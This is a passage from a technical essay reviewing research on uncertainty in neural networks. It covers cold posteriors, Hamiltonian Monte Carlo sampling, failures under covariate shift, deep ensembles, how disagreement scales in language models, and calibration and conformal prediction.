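Radford Neal, whose work on infinitely wide networks started much of this field, says in a reply to the LessWrong dialogue that Bayesian networks beat the alternatives on many small and medium-sized problems, but that large image and language models are too big for anything close to true Bayesian inference. He treats the prior as something to revise. If the posterior conflicts with what one believes after seeing the data, either the prior didn't express one's beliefs or the computation went wrong. For instance, infinitely wide networks lose their internal features only under priors with finite variance, so he recommends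 priors with infinite variance, under which single units can still matter.

Another commenter cites Wald's complete class theorems. Roughly, any method that no other method beats in every possible world is Bayesian for some prior. So a frequentist with a good method has in effect found a good prior, but the theorems don't help anyone find one in advance.

### Cold posteriors

The first big experimental challenge came from researchers who had worked on Bayesian methods themselves. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled weight settings from

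p_T(w | D) ∝ (p(D | w) p(w))^(1/T),

where T is a temperature. At T = 1 this is the posterior. Below 1 it is a cold posterior, which is sharper, and as T goes to zero it shrinks to the single best weight setting. A temperature of 1/10 amounts to counting every training example ten times and narrowing the prior.

In the toy example from the first section, weight settings A and B have posterior probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 and give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. At T = 1/10, the odds for A rise from 2:1 to 2¹⁰:1, or 1,024:1, and the average prediction rises from 0.7 to 0.899. If the model and the prior are right, the sharper posterior is overconfident and should make predictions worse.

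Wenzel and colleagues found that "cold" posteriors, those with a temperature T below 1, gave better predictions than the Bayes posterior at T = 1. They tested ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10, and another network on film reviews. At T = 1, both predicted worse than a single network trained with SGD. The image network improved sharply below T = 1/10 and still beat the single network at T = 1/10,000. For film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian deep network that worked well at T = 1. They also found that many earlier papers had used cold posteriors without drawing attention to it, in one case because of a programming mistake.

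They then looked for the cause:

- Their sampler might have been inaccurate. But when they generated data from the prior itself, so that T = 1 had to be best, the sampler agreed closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and found no benefit from cooling.
- The noise from using a few examples at a time might have distorted the samples. Changing the number of examples per step made little difference.
- The prior might have been bad. When they drew an image network from the standard normal prior, it typically put most CIFAR-10 photographs into the same few classes, whatever they showed. No variance they tried for the Gaussian removed the benefit of cooling, which also grew with the size of the network.

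The prior was the main suspected cause, although Wenzel and colleagues thought it might not be the only one. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021) tried to build better priors by looking at the weights of trained networks. Weights in convolutional layers were correlated with their neighbours, and those in fully connected networks had more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce. Priors with these features improved predictions on several image datasets. They also reduced the benefit of cooling in fully connected networks, but slightly increased it in residual networks, so a poor prior can't be the whole explanation.

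### Sampling with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) put far more computation into the same question in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 of Google's TPU chips. For CIFAR-10 they ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. Each sample took 70,248 steps, so the run used as much computation as over 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training, enough to train about 300,000 networks at 200 passes each.

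Nobody can prove that such chains have converged. They clearly hadn't mixed fully in weight space, but their predictions agreed much better. A standard test found almost no difference between chains for about 91% of the predicted probabilities. Two or three chains were only slightly better than one with a fixed budget, so a single chain seems able to reach functions that predict quite differently.

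The table gives accuracy in per cent on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and on artificially damaged ones. The last column is the share of ordinary photographs for which a method predicted the same class as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. For Hamiltonian Monte Carlo itself, the column compares one chain with the other two.

| Method | Ordinary | Damaged | Same class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6 | 70.9 | 94.0 |
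| Single network | 83.4 | 71.0 | 85.5 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5 | 77.0 | 91.5 |
| Mean-field variational | 86.5 | 75.4 | 88.8 |
| Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics | 89.3 | 78.8 | 91.5 |

On ordinary photographs, the posterior at T = 1 beat a single network by six percentage points and the ensemble by one. This is good evidence against the idea that the true posterior is useless. But Langevin dynamics came within 0.3 points of the posterior's result with 10,000 passes through the data, about one six-thousandth of the computation. The posterior also detected unfamiliar images only slightly better than the ensemble, with AUROCs of 0.857 against 0.853 for CIFAR-100 and 0.881 against 0.853 for house numbers. A specialised detection method reached 0.882 and 0.991 on the same two tests.

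The choice of prior over weights mattered little. On film reviews, a Gaussian prior gave an accuracy of 86.6%, a mixture of two Gaussians 86.3% and a logistic distribution 86.9%. A wide range of variances worked about equally well. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the architecture largely determines the prior over functions, as Wilson and Izmailov had argued in defence of simple Gaussian priors.

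### Where the benefit of cooling came from

Izmailov and colleagues found almost no benefit from cooling, and they attribute most of the earlier result to data augmentation. Engineers routinely flip and shift training photographs at random, so that the network sees many versions of each. This is hard to express in Bayes' rule. A flipped photograph is not an independent example, but it carries some information, so counting each original only once may understate the evidence. When Izmailov and colleagues ran Wenzel and colleagues' code on images without augmentation, the benefit of cooling disappeared.

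Augmentation can't explain the result on film reviews, because Wenzel and colleagues used none there. On the same task and with the same type of network, Izmailov and colleagues found that T = 1 gave the best accuracy. One difference is that their prior had a variance of 1/40, while Wenzel and colleagues' prior had a variance of 1. Wenzel and colleagues tested different variances only on the image network, so the width of the prior remains a plausible cause of their result on the reviews.

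Leaving out augmentation also makes the main comparison less useful to practitioners. Wenzel and colleagues' single ResNet-20, trained with augmentation, reached about 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reached 89.6% without it. The two studies used slightly different versions of the network, and Izmailov and colleagues trained on only 40,960 of the 50,000 images. Still, augmentation is standard and takes almost no extra compute, and it appears to improve accuracy here more than 60 million passes of sampling do.

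Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, give another reason why cooling might help. The usual priors imply a lot of label noise, but people have carefully checked the labels in datasets like CIFAR-10, and someone labelling the same photograph again would almost always give the same answer. Cooling reduces the label noise the model assumes, which brings it closer to what we believe.

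This bears on whether a cold posterior is still Bayesian. Wilson and Izmailov claimed that it is the ordinary posterior of a model with a different likelihood, and Wenzel and colleagues replied that this is wrong. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) shows that it becomes right if one changes the likelihood and the prior together. For a single training example, one can write

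p(y | x, w)^(1/T) = q(y | x, w) × Z(x, w),

where q is the sharpened prediction, rescaled to add up to one, and Z is the sum of p(y | x, w)^(1/T) over all labels. The factor q is a proper likelihood. Z doesn't depend on the observed label, so it can go into the prior. With two labels and T = 1/10, Z is 1 for a network that is certain about the photograph and 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or 1/512, for one that gives each label a probability of 0.5. The new prior therefore strongly favours networks that are certain about the training photographs, in line with Adlam and colleagues' explanation.

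It is an odd prior because it depends on which photographs are in the training set. A strict Bayesian would also make predictions with q, but Wenzel and colleagues used p. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* adds that a wrong prior or likelihood makes cooling helpful only when the ordinary posterior underfits (fits the data too loosely). A low best temperature is therefore a useful warning about the model, but weaker evidence against Bayesian averaging in general.

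### Why the posterior fails on damaged images

It is harder to explain away the result on damaged photographs, a case where people often recommend Bayesian methods. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was no more accurate than a single network and six points less accurate than the ensemble. On the most heavily pixelated photographs, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for a single network.

In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) traced the failure to weights that the training data don't constrain. The corner pixels in the MNIST digits are always black, with the value zero, so multiplying them by first-layer weights gives zero whatever the weights are. The likelihood therefore doesn't depend on these weights, and if the prior treats them as independent of the rest, their posterior is the same as their prior.

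Suppose that fog brightens 100 such pixels to 0.5, and that the prior on each weight is a standard normal. Together, the pixels add a random number with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5 × √100 = 5 to the input of each hidden unit, and this number differs between posterior samples. Averaging over the samples doesn't cancel out the effect, because the units are nonlinear. For example, a ReLU unit with an input of −1 should output 0. If the fog shifts its input by +5 or −5 with equal chance, it outputs 4 half the time and 0 otherwise, so its mean output is 2.

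Ordinary training with weight decay doesn't have this problem, since weight decay pushes any weight that doesn't improve the fit towards zero. The corner pixels then don't affect the network's output, even when they light up. The same is true for the members of a deep ensemble.

This can also happen with pixels that vary. If two neighbouring pixels always have the same value in training, the data can determine the sum of their weights but not the difference. With independent Gaussian priors of variance s², the difference keeps its prior variance of 2s² however many examples there are. If noise then makes the two pixels differ, this random difference in weights affects the network's output. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues show that any linear dependency among the inputs has this effect, which fits their finding that noise did the most damage.

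They also tested smaller networks on other kinds of shift. On foggy or brightened digits, a posterior with one common prior was no more accurate than random guessing, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. When they trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits and tested them on house numbers, the posteriors did almost 20 points worse than a single network. Priors that allow more extreme weights didn't solve the problem. Cooling helped with some kinds of noise but made results worse on brightened and striped digits. A new prior with a small variance in directions where the training inputs hardly vary did help.

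The sceptics are right about the prior here. A standard normal prior on every weight implies that a corner pixel is as likely to matter as one in the middle of the digit, which nobody believes. The prior's exact form made little difference to accuracy on film reviews because the data mostly outweigh the prior on familiar inputs, but on unfamiliar inputs the prior can determine the prediction.

But the posterior is right about what the data show. The training set contains no information about what a bright corner pixel means, and the samples differ in how they treat one because of that uncertainty. Those differences might be useful to someone who wants a warning before trusting the network, but weights near zero are better for getting the best available answer.

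### Larger networks

Sampling for 60 million passes is infeasible for a language model, which leaves cruder approximations. In *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, Shen and colleagues (2024) argue that variational inference, one such approximation, works well for large networks, contrary to what researchers long thought. Like Bayes by Backprop, their optimiser, IVON, learns a Gaussian for every weight, but it stores a curvature estimate instead of a standard deviation. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, stores about as many numbers, so the two need nearly the same resources. When they trained the language model GPT-2 and several image networks from scratch, IVON matched or beat Adam and gave better uncertainty estimates.

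This largely answers the complaint about computation, at least up to the size of GPT-2, which is small by today's standards. It doesn't address the complaint about priors, because a Gaussian with independent weights around one solution is far from the full posterior. For models with billions of weights, the newest results are mostly about Bayesian adapters, and Samplawski and colleagues found that simple temperature scaling was often competitive with them.

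Wenzel and colleagues wrote in early 2020 that no company had publicly reported using a Bayesian neural network in its products. In November 2024, many of the best-known researchers working on these methods met at a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI*, the seminar report by Fortuin, Khan and colleagues, acknowledges that the methods often "underdeliver in terms of real-world impact". It attributes this to the difficulty of approximating posteriors and the lack of flexible priors and good tests, and says that researchers often expect too much and overlook simpler tools such as conformal prediction.

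The participants debated whether Bayesian methods are useless if they can't scale to large language models. Those who thought they were still useful pointed to scientific experiments and other problems with little data, and suggested using language models as priors. The participants thought other methods could sometimes provide uncertainty estimates too. They saw the ability to take in new data without complete retraining as more distinctive of Bayesian models.

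One talk questioned whether the initial training of a language model needs a Bayesian treatment at all. Laurence Aitchison argued that the standard training objective is already equivalent to Bayesian model averaging if the model sees each example only once. The chain rule of probability gives some idea why:

log p(D) = log p(y₁) + log p(y₂ | y₁) + log p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) + …

Each term scores a prediction of new data from the data before it. The training loss does the same when a model is trained on each example only once, so the model can't lower its loss by memorising. This argument fails when training repeats examples, as fine-tuning on a small dataset usually does, and Aitchison sees more use for Bayesian methods there. The argument also applies only to data like the training data, so it doesn't show that a model will handle distribution shift well.

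### Ensembles without a prior

If ensembles do most of what the posterior does, perhaps we can justify them without a prior. Jain and Bates attempt this in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* using the bootstrap, a frequentist method. They retrain the model many times, each time with new random weights on the training examples. The disagreement among the retrained models estimates how much the prediction depends on which examples happened to be in the data.

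They prove that, for large n and under standard conditions, this disagreement approaches the Bayesian mutual information. With two classes, both are approximately

v / (2p(1 − p)),

where p is the true probability of the first class and v is the variance of the estimated probability, which shrinks like 1/n. A variance of 0.01 therefore gives 0.02 nats when p is 0.5 and 0.056 nats when p is 0.9. The same spread counts for more when the outcome itself is nearly certain.

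Retrained networks disagree both because the training examples are reweighted each time and because each run starts from a new random seed. Jain and Bates separated these two sources of disagreement, then compared the part due to the seed with the disagreement within a deep ensemble, whose members all train on the same data.

| Task | Data part ÷ seed part | Ensemble ÷ seed part |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.94 |
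| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| News topics | 0.42 | 0.88 |

By these figures, a deep ensemble captures roughly 78% of the total disagreement on CIFAR-10 (0.94/1.21) and 54% on the skin lesion data (0.83/1.55), which had only 900 training images. It also ranks inputs in nearly the same order as the seed part does.

The measurements are useful, but the theorem doesn't cover the larger part of the uncertainty in real networks, which comes from the seed. It assumes that only one weight setting gives the true probabilities and that training finds the best fit. Under those conditions, the seed makes no difference, so all members of a deep ensemble agree and all the uncertainty comes from the data. Jain and Bates acknowledge that the assumption of a single correct weight setting is doubtful for deep networks. They show that one can measure disagreement without choosing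 a prior, but we still lack a proof that disagreement between seeds gives the right amount of uncertainty.

### Tests that could decide the question

Existing comparisons vary too many things at once. A fairer one would give every method the same amount of computation, both for training and for each prediction. For example, 10,000 passes through the data are enough for one long chain of Langevin dynamics or for 50 networks trained for 200 passes each. All methods should use data augmentation or none should. If researchers tune the temperature of the posterior on held-out data, they should tune the single network and the ensemble in the same way.

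Researchers who compute the posterior should state the prior in advance and show what functions it favours, as Wenzel and colleagues did by drawing networks from it. This matters most under distribution shift. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues designed their improved prior after seeing how the usual one fails, so it should also be tested on kinds of input corruption they hadn't studied. Such tests should vary the inputs in ways that the training data never did. They should report accuracy and disagreement separately, since the posterior's predictions can be less accurate even when disagreement among networks drawn from it gives a useful warning.

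If a posterior with a prior chosen in advance outperformed an ensemble with the same compute on tests like these, the sceptics would lose their best argument. But if the posterior does better only after researchers adjust the prior and temperature for each new kind of shift, then Gelada and Buckman are right that the prior is just another setting to tune.

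## What happens to disagreement as networks grow

An ensemble whose members all make the same predictions is one model stored several times. Large networks often agree with each other more than small ones do, so separately trained networks might become the same model as they grow. They could agree because they are approaching the truth or because they make the same errors, and we can't tell which from the predictions alone.

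### Agreement during training

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, studied Pythia language models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, using five copies of each size that differed only in the random seed. They measured how much the copies' next-word predictions differed at many points during training.

For the first 16 steps, every copy gives all words about the same probability. The copies then become much more alike until about step 256, as they learn how common each word is but still ignore the context. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they become less alike, because each begins to use the context in its own way. After that, copies of the larger models slowly converge, while copies of the smallest models end training about as far apart as they began.

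The loss fell throughout, so between steps 256 and 2,000 the copies moved closer to the true distribution but further from each other. They had agreed more earlier, when they had learned little beyond word frequencies. The later convergence was uneven, with copies agreeing well on common words and on grammatical words such as "the" but ending up further apart on rare words than before training.

### A bound on disagreement

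There is a theoretical reason to expect more agreement from larger networks. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, measure the disagreement D between two networks by the average squared difference of their outputs. For squared error, it satisfies

D = 2 × (error of network 1 + error of network 2 − 2 × error of their average).

Suppose both are the best possible networks with n units. Their average is itself a network with 2n units, since one can run the two side by side and average the outputs. Its error can't be lower than that of the best network with 2n units. If R(n) is the lowest error that n units allow, then

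D ≤ 4 × (R(n) − R(2n)).

For example, if doubling the size lowers the error from 0.10 to 0.09, the disagreement is at most 0.04. An error that starts at 1 or less can fall by 0.01 no more than 100 times, so disagreement must be small for most sizes.

The proof assumes that training finds nearly the best network of each size, among all layouts of connections, and it covers only inputs like those in training. The bound on disagreement depends on how much doubling the networks' size would reduce their error, not on how low their error already is. If doubling wouldn't reduce it at all, two networks that each have an error of 0.10 must agree perfectly despite that error.

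### Visible and invisible uncertainty

In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo measure how much of a network's error shows up as disagreement. A language model's loss is the average of −log q(y), where q(y) is the probability it gave to the word y that came next. If p is the true distribution of the next word, the loss is

L(q) = E + average of KL(p ‖ q).

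E is the irreducible loss, the entropy of the text itself, which even a perfect predictor would have. The rest is the reducible loss. For an ensemble of S networks with mean loss L̄, whose pooled prediction has the loss L_pool, one can write

L̄ − E = (L̄ − L_pool) + (L_pool − E).

This is true of any numbers, but the first bracket turns out to measure disagreement. The pooled prediction is the geometric mean of the members' predictions, divided by a number Z so that the probabilities add up to one:

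log q_pool(y) = (1/S) Σ log q_s(y) − log Z.

The members' mean loss therefore exceeds the pool's loss by −log Z, whatever the next word is. We can calculate Z from the predictions without knowing the right answer. The quantity −log Z is zero when the members agree and grows as they differ, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call this part of the reducible loss visible. The second bracket is the invisible part, which is the reducible loss that remains after the members' predictions are pooled.

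Suppose the next word is "yes" with a true probability of 0.9, and two networks give it 0.8 and 0.5. Their odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 1, with a geometric mean of 2 to 1, so the pool gives "yes" a probability of 0.667. The networks' reducible losses are 0.0367 and 0.3681 nats, with a mean of 0.2024, while the pool's is 0.1497. The visible part is the difference, 0.0527 nats, or 26% of the mean. If both networks had given 0.5, the mean reducible loss would be 0.3681 and none of it would be visible.

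Ravanbakhsh and colleagues treat the reducible loss as epistemic uncertainty, which requires the networks to be calibrated. They checked this on 45 public language models by fitting corrections that depend only on a model's predictions, and these reduced the loss by less than 0.34%. But a calibrated network can still lack knowledge, like a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains on 30% of days. If every member of an ensemble predicts only the overall word frequencies, as the Pythia copies roughly did at step 256, their disagreement reveals none of the knowledge they lack.

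They attribute the invisible part of the error mainly to limited network size, because no network in the family can represent the true distribution. Errors from limited data or the optimiser are also invisible if the members share them. A Bayesian posterior over the weights of one architecture can't reveal size-related errors either, since every weight setting it covers has the same size limit.

### How fast each part shrinks

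Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied how the two parts change with size, using public language models and a family of models they trained themselves, which read text one character at a time. In most of the ensembles, the networks differ only in the random seed. Each Qwen ensemble instead pairs a Qwen2.5 model with a Qwen3 model of similar size, so its members also differ in training data and method. The researchers tested all the ensembles on web text from August 2026 to reduce the chance that the public models had seen it in training.

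Both parts fall roughly as a power of the number of weights N. An exponent of 0.2 means the quantity is proportional to N^(−0.2). The last column of the table gives the visible share of the reducible loss extrapolated to a trillion weights, with its range across different estimates of the irreducible loss.

| Family | Weights | Visible exponent | Invisible exponent | Visible share at 1 trillion |
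|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70–405 million | 0.200 | 0.285 | 19% (12–23%) |
| DataDecide, C4 text | 76 million–1.3 billion | 0.162 | 0.240 | 17% (10–20%) |
| DataDecide, Dolma text | 190 million–1.3 billion | 0.152 | 0.256 | 19% (11–23%) |
| Qwen pairs | 0.5–15 billion | 0.118 | 0.276 | 33% (17–42%) |
| Delphi | 0.4–9.7 billion | 0.200 | 0.326 | 20% (11–25%) |
| Character models | 0.9–170 million | 0.082 | 0.170 | 13% (11–14%) |

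Disagreement falls as models grow in every family, with exponents between 0.08 and 0.20, but the invisible part of the reducible loss falls faster. With the Qwen exponents, a tenfold increase in model size multiplies disagreement by 10^(−0.118) = 0.76 and the invisible part by 10^(−0.276) = 0.53. If, for illustration, 10 of an original 100 units of reducible loss were visible, 7.6 visible and 47.7 invisible units would remain. The visible share would rise from 10% to about 14%, even though disagreement would fall by about a quarter.

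These networks become more alike as they grow, but very slowly. With the Qwen exponent, a model must be about 350 times as large to halve the disagreement. If larger networks averaged independent sub-models in proportion to their size, the exponent would be 1 and disagreement would fall much faster. Disagreement persists longest on words that are hard to predict, which fits what Fehlauer and colleagues found for rare words.

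More training data made little difference to disagreement among the character models once they had seen about 25 bytes of text per weight. Image networks seem to behave differently. In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) trained them on growing portions of standard datasets and found that disagreement usually fell as a power of the amount of data. As model size increased, disagreement fell in vision transformers, while in residual networks it rose with the variational optimiser IVON but not with dropout. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues argue that all such results describe only the visible part of epistemic uncertainty.

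### The unknown irreducible loss

Nobody knows the true entropy of web text, and the visible share depends on it. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate the irreducible loss at 0.317 nats per byte, with a plausible range of 0.260 to 0.334. The top of the range is the lowest loss that any model they tested achieved. Their measurements for the Delphi family show how much this matters. The mean loss fell from 0.665 for the smallest models to 0.446 for the largest, and disagreement from 0.0309 to 0.0162. Dividing disagreement by the loss above each assumed floor gives these visible shares:

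| Assumed irreducible loss | 447 million weights | 9.7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| 0.260 | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| 0.317 | 8.9% | 12.6% |
| 0.334 | 9.3% | 14.4% |

In all four groups of public models, the visible share rises with size if the irreducible loss is above a threshold. The threshold is between 0.14 and 0.20 depending on the family, which is below the whole plausible range. The share falls with size if the irreducible loss is set to zero, but that would mean a perfect predictor could foresee every character of every web page. The direction of the trend therefore seems fairly safe, but the size of the increase is uncertain. A separate check used a stronger model's predictions in place of the true distribution, and the visible share again rose overall with size in all five groups tested.

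The extrapolations to a trillion weights are weaker evidence because they assume that the invisible part follows a power law, and a power law for the total reducible loss fits the data about equally well. Under that alternative, the visible share would eventually pass 100%, which is impossible, so at least one of the fitted laws would have to break down at larger sizes. The slow fall in disagreement doesn't depend on either assumption, because measuring it requires no estimate of the irreducible loss.

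### Members that share part of their training

Training several large language models from scratch is expensive. A cheaper method is late branching, in which one trains a single network part of the way, copies it, and continues each copy separately on the remaining data in a different order. Using the character models, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared pairs made this way with pairs trained independently. If f is the fraction of training that the members share, the share of disagreement lost is roughly

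0.857 × f^0.445.

The fitted curve therefore implies that members that share half their training disagree about 63% less than independent runs. This is an estimate, since the actual branches came after 0.5%, 2.5%, 12.5% and 62.5% of training. In the largest model, these branches disagreed about 10%, 17%, 31% and 62% less than independent runs on held-out text. The formula fails for members that share all their training, because it gives a reduction of 86% when identical members have no disagreement at all. Each model size also had only one original run and one independent run.

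Sharing half the training between two networks saves only a quarter of the computation. Even sharing just the first tenth removes about 31% of their disagreement and saves 5% of the computation. The training phases that Fehlauer and colleagues observed may explain why early training matters so much. Pythia copies diverged within the first 2,000 of 143,000 steps, as each developed its own way of using context. A copy made later would start with the original's way of using context.

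Adapter ensembles lose more disagreement than ensembles that train every weight. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues froze a network after 62.5% of its training and trained two low-rank adapters on the remaining data. The pair kept only 9–18% of the disagreement of independent runs, while copies with all weights free to change kept 25–38%. The pooled adapters also predicted worse than a single network that continued training. This is a serious limitation for Bayesian adapters and for methods such as SWAG that sample around one solution. However, the experiment continued the original training, and adapters for a new task may differ in more useful ways.

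One can try to restore the lost disagreement by rewarding it. Adding such a reward to one branch made disagreement 2.3 to 2.7 times as large, but it also made the members worse predictors, which cancelled 93–106% of the benefit to the pool. Much of the added disagreement therefore came from new errors and did not reveal existing ones.

### Several networks or one larger one

If disagreement shrinks so slowly, it might make sense to divide a large number of weights among several networks instead of putting them all in one. Earlier work on images supported this. Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov's *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (2020) reported that sixteen thin networks reached 82.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 80.6% for one wide network with the same total number of weights. *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* (2020) reported the same kind of advantage over a range of total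 weight counts.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, asked whether ensembles offer anything that a larger network can't. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network that had the same average error on CIFAR-10. The ensemble and the wider network mostly improved on a single ResNet-18 on the same images, with a correlation of 0.81, or 0.76 on a newer set of test images. They concluded that disagreement estimates how much a larger network would improve the prediction, which fits the bound of Eaton and colleagues. Ensembles also lost about as much accuracy under distribution shift as single networks that were equally accurate on ordinary images.

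The two sets of results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Abe and colleagues matched the ensemble and the single network by performance and found that they behaved alike. Chirkova and colleagues matched them by size and found that the ensemble was more accurate.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared ensembles of language models with single larger networks at equal budgets. An ensemble has the lower loss if pooling reduces loss by more than the larger network's extra weights would. Most ensembles had a higher loss than the larger network, although the gap generally narrowed with size. Disagreement falls more slowly than the benefit of extra weights, so their fitted laws predict that ensembles will eventually do better. For two Pythia models against one of twice the size, trained on the same data, the predicted crossing point is between 3 trillion and 1,600 trillion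 weights per member, which is too wide a range to be useful for planning. For DataDecide models with equal training compute, it is between 20 billion and 750 billion.

There are already a few exceptions. Two DataDecide models with 371 million weights each had a pooled loss of 0.559, compared with 0.565 for a single model with 759 million weights trained on the same data. But a model with 598 million weights, trained on more data with the same compute, tied with the pair. Ensembles also beat larger models in several tests on chess games, chemical formulas, folk tunes and formal proofs, where their members disagreed more than they did on ordinary text.

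Such wins don't contradict the argument that a larger network can always copy the ensemble. Doubling the width of an ordinary dense layer quadruples its weights, so a network with twice as many weights as one member is usually too narrow to hold two members side by side. Training also doesn't always find the best network that a given size allows, especially when data are scarce.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied that case by training language models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They tuned weight decay and the number of passes through the data for each model size. The loss of a single model approached an estimated limit of 3.43 as the model grew. An ensemble of models with 300 million weights each approached 3.34 as they added members, and three members were enough to beat the single model's limit.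 They think each member may learn different features of the same data. The result is good evidence for ensembles when text runs out before compute, but it extrapolates from models with at most 1.4 billion weights.

Kim and colleagues trained one model with 300 million weights to imitate an ensemble of eight. It kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best single model of that size, which was enough to beat the estimated limit of 3.43. A single setting of the weights can therefore capture most of the predictive improvement from averaging, but anyone who keeps only that network can no longer measure how much the eight disagreed.

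### Networks that agree where they are wrong

Networks can also agree without being large. Graph neural networks make predictions about linked data, such as molecules or roads, by repeatedly combining information from neighbouring points. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) tested ensembles of these networks on eight datasets and found that the members disagreed very little. Earlier papers on image networks had reported that ensembles gave the correct labels about 20% more probability than single networks. For graph classification the gain was below 1%, and for numerical predictions it was typically about 5%. Most of the gain on numerical predictions came from a better average guess.

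The networks' predictions stayed similar even where their errors grew. Vieira and colleagues trained networks on sparsely connected parts of two graphs and tested them on densely connected parts. On one graph, the share of variance that the ensemble explained fell from 60% to 36%, but its likelihood was still less than 3% better than a single network's. On the other, a road network, the ensemble predicted traffic speeds better than a constant guess, but was so overconfident that its negative log likelihood was 2.39, worse than the 1.37 for a forecast that gave every road the same average speed and spread. A Bayesian graph network trained by variational inference scored 1.32, and a Gaussian process on the graph scored 0.98.

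The members had not converged to the same list of weights. Averaging their weights usually gave a network worse than any ordinary member, as one would expect even if they were only reordered copies of each other. Vieira and colleagues instead explain the agreement by the way these networks smooth their predictions across neighbours. They measure smoothness by the sum of squared differences between linked points, and prove that if the members fit the training labels exactly, then

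total variance between members ≤ (ρ − ρ_min)/λ.

Here ρ is an upper limit on the average of that sum across members, ρ_min is the smallest sum that fits the labels, and λ is larger when the unlabelled points are better connected to the labelled ones.

Suppose three road junctions lie in a row, with a measured speed of 50 km/h at both ends. If a network predicts 50 + z in the middle, the squared differences between neighbouring junctions sum to 2z². The smallest possible sum is zero, and λ is 2. If smoothing keeps the average sum at 2 or less, the members' predictions for the middle junction have a variance of at most 1, and so a standard deviation of at most 1 km/h. If roadworks have slowed traffic there to 20 km/h, every member is wrong by about 30 km/h, and the error can't be detected from their disagreement.

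## What an uncertainty estimate can and cannot say about a trained network

In the road example, disagreement correctly measures how much the ensemble's members differ, but a driver wants to know whether the forecast is wrong. Each kind of uncertainty estimate measures one narrow quantity, and only under an assumption that can fail without visible signs.

### Calibration is an average

Calibration is an average over a population of inputs, so it can hide errors in parts of that population. Suppose a network gives every diagnosis a confidence of 80% and is right for 90% of patients at one hospital and 70% at another. If both hospitals send equal numbers of patients, the network is perfectly calibrated on the pooled data, even though its confidence is 10 points too high at the second hospital.

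Like the forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day, a predictor that always outputs the base rate is calibrated but nearly useless. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, explain how the Brier score exposes this. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), and it splits into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + base-rate variance.

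Resolution measures how far the observed frequencies in different groups of predictions lie from the base rate. If half of all patients have a disease, a predictor that always outputs 0.5 has a Brier score of 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. Another predictor gives half the patients 0.9 and the other half 0.1, and both numbers match the observed frequencies. Both predictors have a calibration error of zero, but the second has a resolution of 0.4² = 0.16, so its score is 0.09.

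The expected calibration error also depends on how predictions are grouped into bins. For example, a network might make half its predictions at 0.62 confidence and get 52% of them right, and make the other half at 0.68 confidence and get 78% right. If all the predictions share one bin, their average confidence and accuracy are both 0.65, so the error is zero. If each half has its own bin, the error is 0.1. Lin and colleagues note that such choices can change which method comes out best.

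A well-calibrated language model can still make things up. Lin and colleagues cite a theorem by Kalai and Vempala about arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, that appear only once in the training text. It shows that a calibrated model must make false statements of this kind at a rate that depends on how common such facts are.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels instead of a probability, and guarantees that the set contains the right label at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. The guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with a set of calibration cases, meaning that every order of the cases is equally probable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) sets out the most common version, split conformal prediction, which works as follows for a permitted error rate α:

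1. Train the network as usual, and set aside n labelled cases that it has not seen.
2. Give each of these cases a score for how badly the prediction fits the true label, such as 1 minus the probability of that label.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new input, output every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

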